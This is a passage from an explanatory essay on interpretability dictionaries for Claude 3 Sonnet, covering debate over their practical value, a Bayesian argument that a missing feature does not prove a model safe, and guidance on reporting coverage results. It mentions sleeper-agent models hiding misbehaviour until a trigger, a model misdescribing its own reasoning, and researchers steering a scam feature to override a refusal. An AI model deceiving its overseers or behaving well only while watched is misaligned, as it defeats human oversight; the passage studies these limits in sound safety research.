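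Another commenter replied that nobody needs all the features. He or she had helped train an autoencoder on chess games alone, found that all of its features were about chess, and so advised people who care about particular concepts to train the dictionary on plenty of text that contains them. Muhamed and colleagues' later work on physics papers supports this advice, at least for concepts that someone already knows to look for.

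Some critics objected to the research programme as a whole. They argued that Anthropic had published striking examples, chosen because they worked, without showing that dictionaries were better than existing tools at any practical task. They wanted the researchers to choose a set of changes to a model's behaviour in advance, make them with the dictionary, and compare the results with those of other methods. They also worried that confident summaries would mislead policymakers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already written in a policy memo that recent advances "have resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes.

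Defenders answered that the firm was responsible for its own false statement and that Anthropic's researchers had never claimed to have solved the problem. They also thought it was useful to learn whether the method worked on a large model, since it might not have.

The paper supports both sides. Templeton and colleagues write that they have not shown that any feature is useful for safety, and that they have not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering a model. In a small comparison, they computed directions from the same few examples they had used to find the features. They could not interpret these directions, which mostly failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. They limit this result to cases with very few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that dictionaries rarely improve on ordinary probes for detecting known concepts, which strengthens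 the critics' case on practical value. The charge that Anthropic concealed the gaps is much weaker, because the company stated them in both the paper and the news post.

### Why a missing feature does not show that a model is safe

In the TIME article, Chris Olah of Anthropic hoped that researchers might one day be able to tell whether models "actually are safe, or whether they just appear safe". Perrigo also quotes his condition, which was that people would first have to really understand these systems. A complete dictionary seems to offer a simple way to do it:

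1. The dictionary has a feature for every concept that the model represents.
2. A search finds no feature for a certain dangerous behaviour.
3. Therefore, the model does not represent that behaviour.
4. A model cannot do something that it does not represent.
5. Therefore, the model will not behave in that way.

Because the dictionary's coverage is incomplete, the model may represent a behaviour even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, including those with no feature in its dictionary.

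An incomplete dictionary can still provide some evidence. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model represents the behaviour, and let $c$ be the dictionary's coverage of concepts of that kind. If the search never overlooks a feature or accepts a wrong one, the probability that the model represents the behaviour even though the search found nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

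| Coverage, $c$ | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 90% | $p$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 78% | 98% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% | 83% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 50% |

The columns on the right are the realistic ones for broad concepts such as betrayal. Templeton and colleagues consider it unsurprising that Claude has features for deception and similar behaviour, because its training text must have included many stories of people betraying one another. If a search for such a concept found nothing, the best explanation would nearly always be a gap in the dictionary. A low $p$ is more plausible for an obscure concept, such as one step in making a particular weapon, but dictionaries cover these concepts worst because they are rare in text.

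Even if a future dictionary had features for all 32 boroughs and every city on Anthropic's list, that result would not give the coverage of dangerous behaviours, which the formula requires. A plan to behave well until nobody is watching has no standard name, and the text where it occurs may never describe it. Researchers can't search a body of text for such a plan as they can for "Camden", so they can't use the frequency rule either. The behaviour might also arise mostly in conversations with users, a format that was absent from the dictionaries' training text.

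Templeton and colleagues give a reason for optimism about that last problem. Many of their features respond both to discussion of a concept and to examples of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for instance, responds to essays about insecure code and to insecure code itself. If this holds generally, training text that discusses a danger might be enough to produce a feature that also detects real examples of it. They call the observation very preliminary.

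A more relevant coverage test would use models known to have a dangerous behaviour. Researchers could train several models to misbehave only after a secret signal, train a dictionary on each, and record how often someone unaware of the behaviour could find a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues ask, as a question for future work, which features activate in such models, known as sleeper agents. Even a good result on this test would apply mainly to behaviour similar to what the researchers had trained in.

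The argument would have a weakness even with a complete dictionary, because a model can do harm without representing it as harm. It might write insecure code by mistake, or it could combine several harmless concepts into a dangerous plan that has no feature of its own.

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions from what they fail to find. By March 2025, Anthropic was tracing its models' reasoning with a newer tool called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns features that span several layers. Fortune (2025) reported that a model, when asked an easy question, sometimes described a calculation it had apparently never done. Josh Batson of Anthropic said the company's techniques revealed "no evidence at all" of the calculation. This claim is much narrower than one about everything a model might do, and researchers can check it by testing whether the same tool detects calculations that do take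 place. Without that check, they can't rule out that the tool missed this one.

### A feature's presence does not show behaviour either

Calling a model dangerous because its dictionary contains an alarming feature would be just as wrong. Anthropic described a feature for sycophantic praise and wrote that its presence did not mean Claude would be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be".

For example, the scam email feature is active when Claude reads a scam, so it presumably helps the model recognise one and warn the user. Claude normally refused when asked to write an email requesting money, but it wrote a scam when Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its maximum activation. The same feature can therefore be involved in both preventing and causing harm, and an inventory that lists only "scam emails" does not distinguish the two.

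A feature can be active at a suspicious moment for an innocent reason. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and set aside features that were also active on a question about the weather. One remaining feature represents an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers point out that the model might use such a feature when explaining that it was trained to be harmless. They argue that the existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that the better question is when the features become active, which a coverage test does not address.

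### What an accurate report should include

Most of the misunderstandings above come from leaving out one of a few facts. The table gives them for the borough result.

| What to report | For the London boroughs |
|---|---|
| The list, and whether the model knows the items | 32 boroughs, all of which Claude 3 Sonnet could list; no published results for individual boroughs |
| The matching rule | a human rater accepts a machine-written explanation of one of the five most active features as mainly about the borough or part of it |
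| Live features | about 12 million, in a dictionary of 34 million |
| Layer | the residual stream at the middle layer |
| Active features per token | fewer than 300 on average |
| Frequency range of the items | not published |
| Known errors | no error rate for the rater, no measure of the matched features' sensitivity, one training run |

The table should include the number of active features because when more features are active, more compete for the five places that the rater examines. Researchers also disagree about the right number. *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) mentions a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models, but Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, replied that the true number might be very high.

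For other lists, the known errors would include mistakes in the word counts. A report on OpenAI's test would need to describe the 61 tasks instead of the list, and the loss instead of the matching rule.

When there is room for only two sentences, the borough result could read as follows:

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found features for about 60% of London's boroughs in a dictionary of about 12 million live features trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A human rater judged machine-written explanations of the features most active on each borough's name. A missing feature may reflect a gap in the dictionary, a mistake in the test or a different way of representing the borough. It does not show that the model lacked information about the borough, because the model could list every one.
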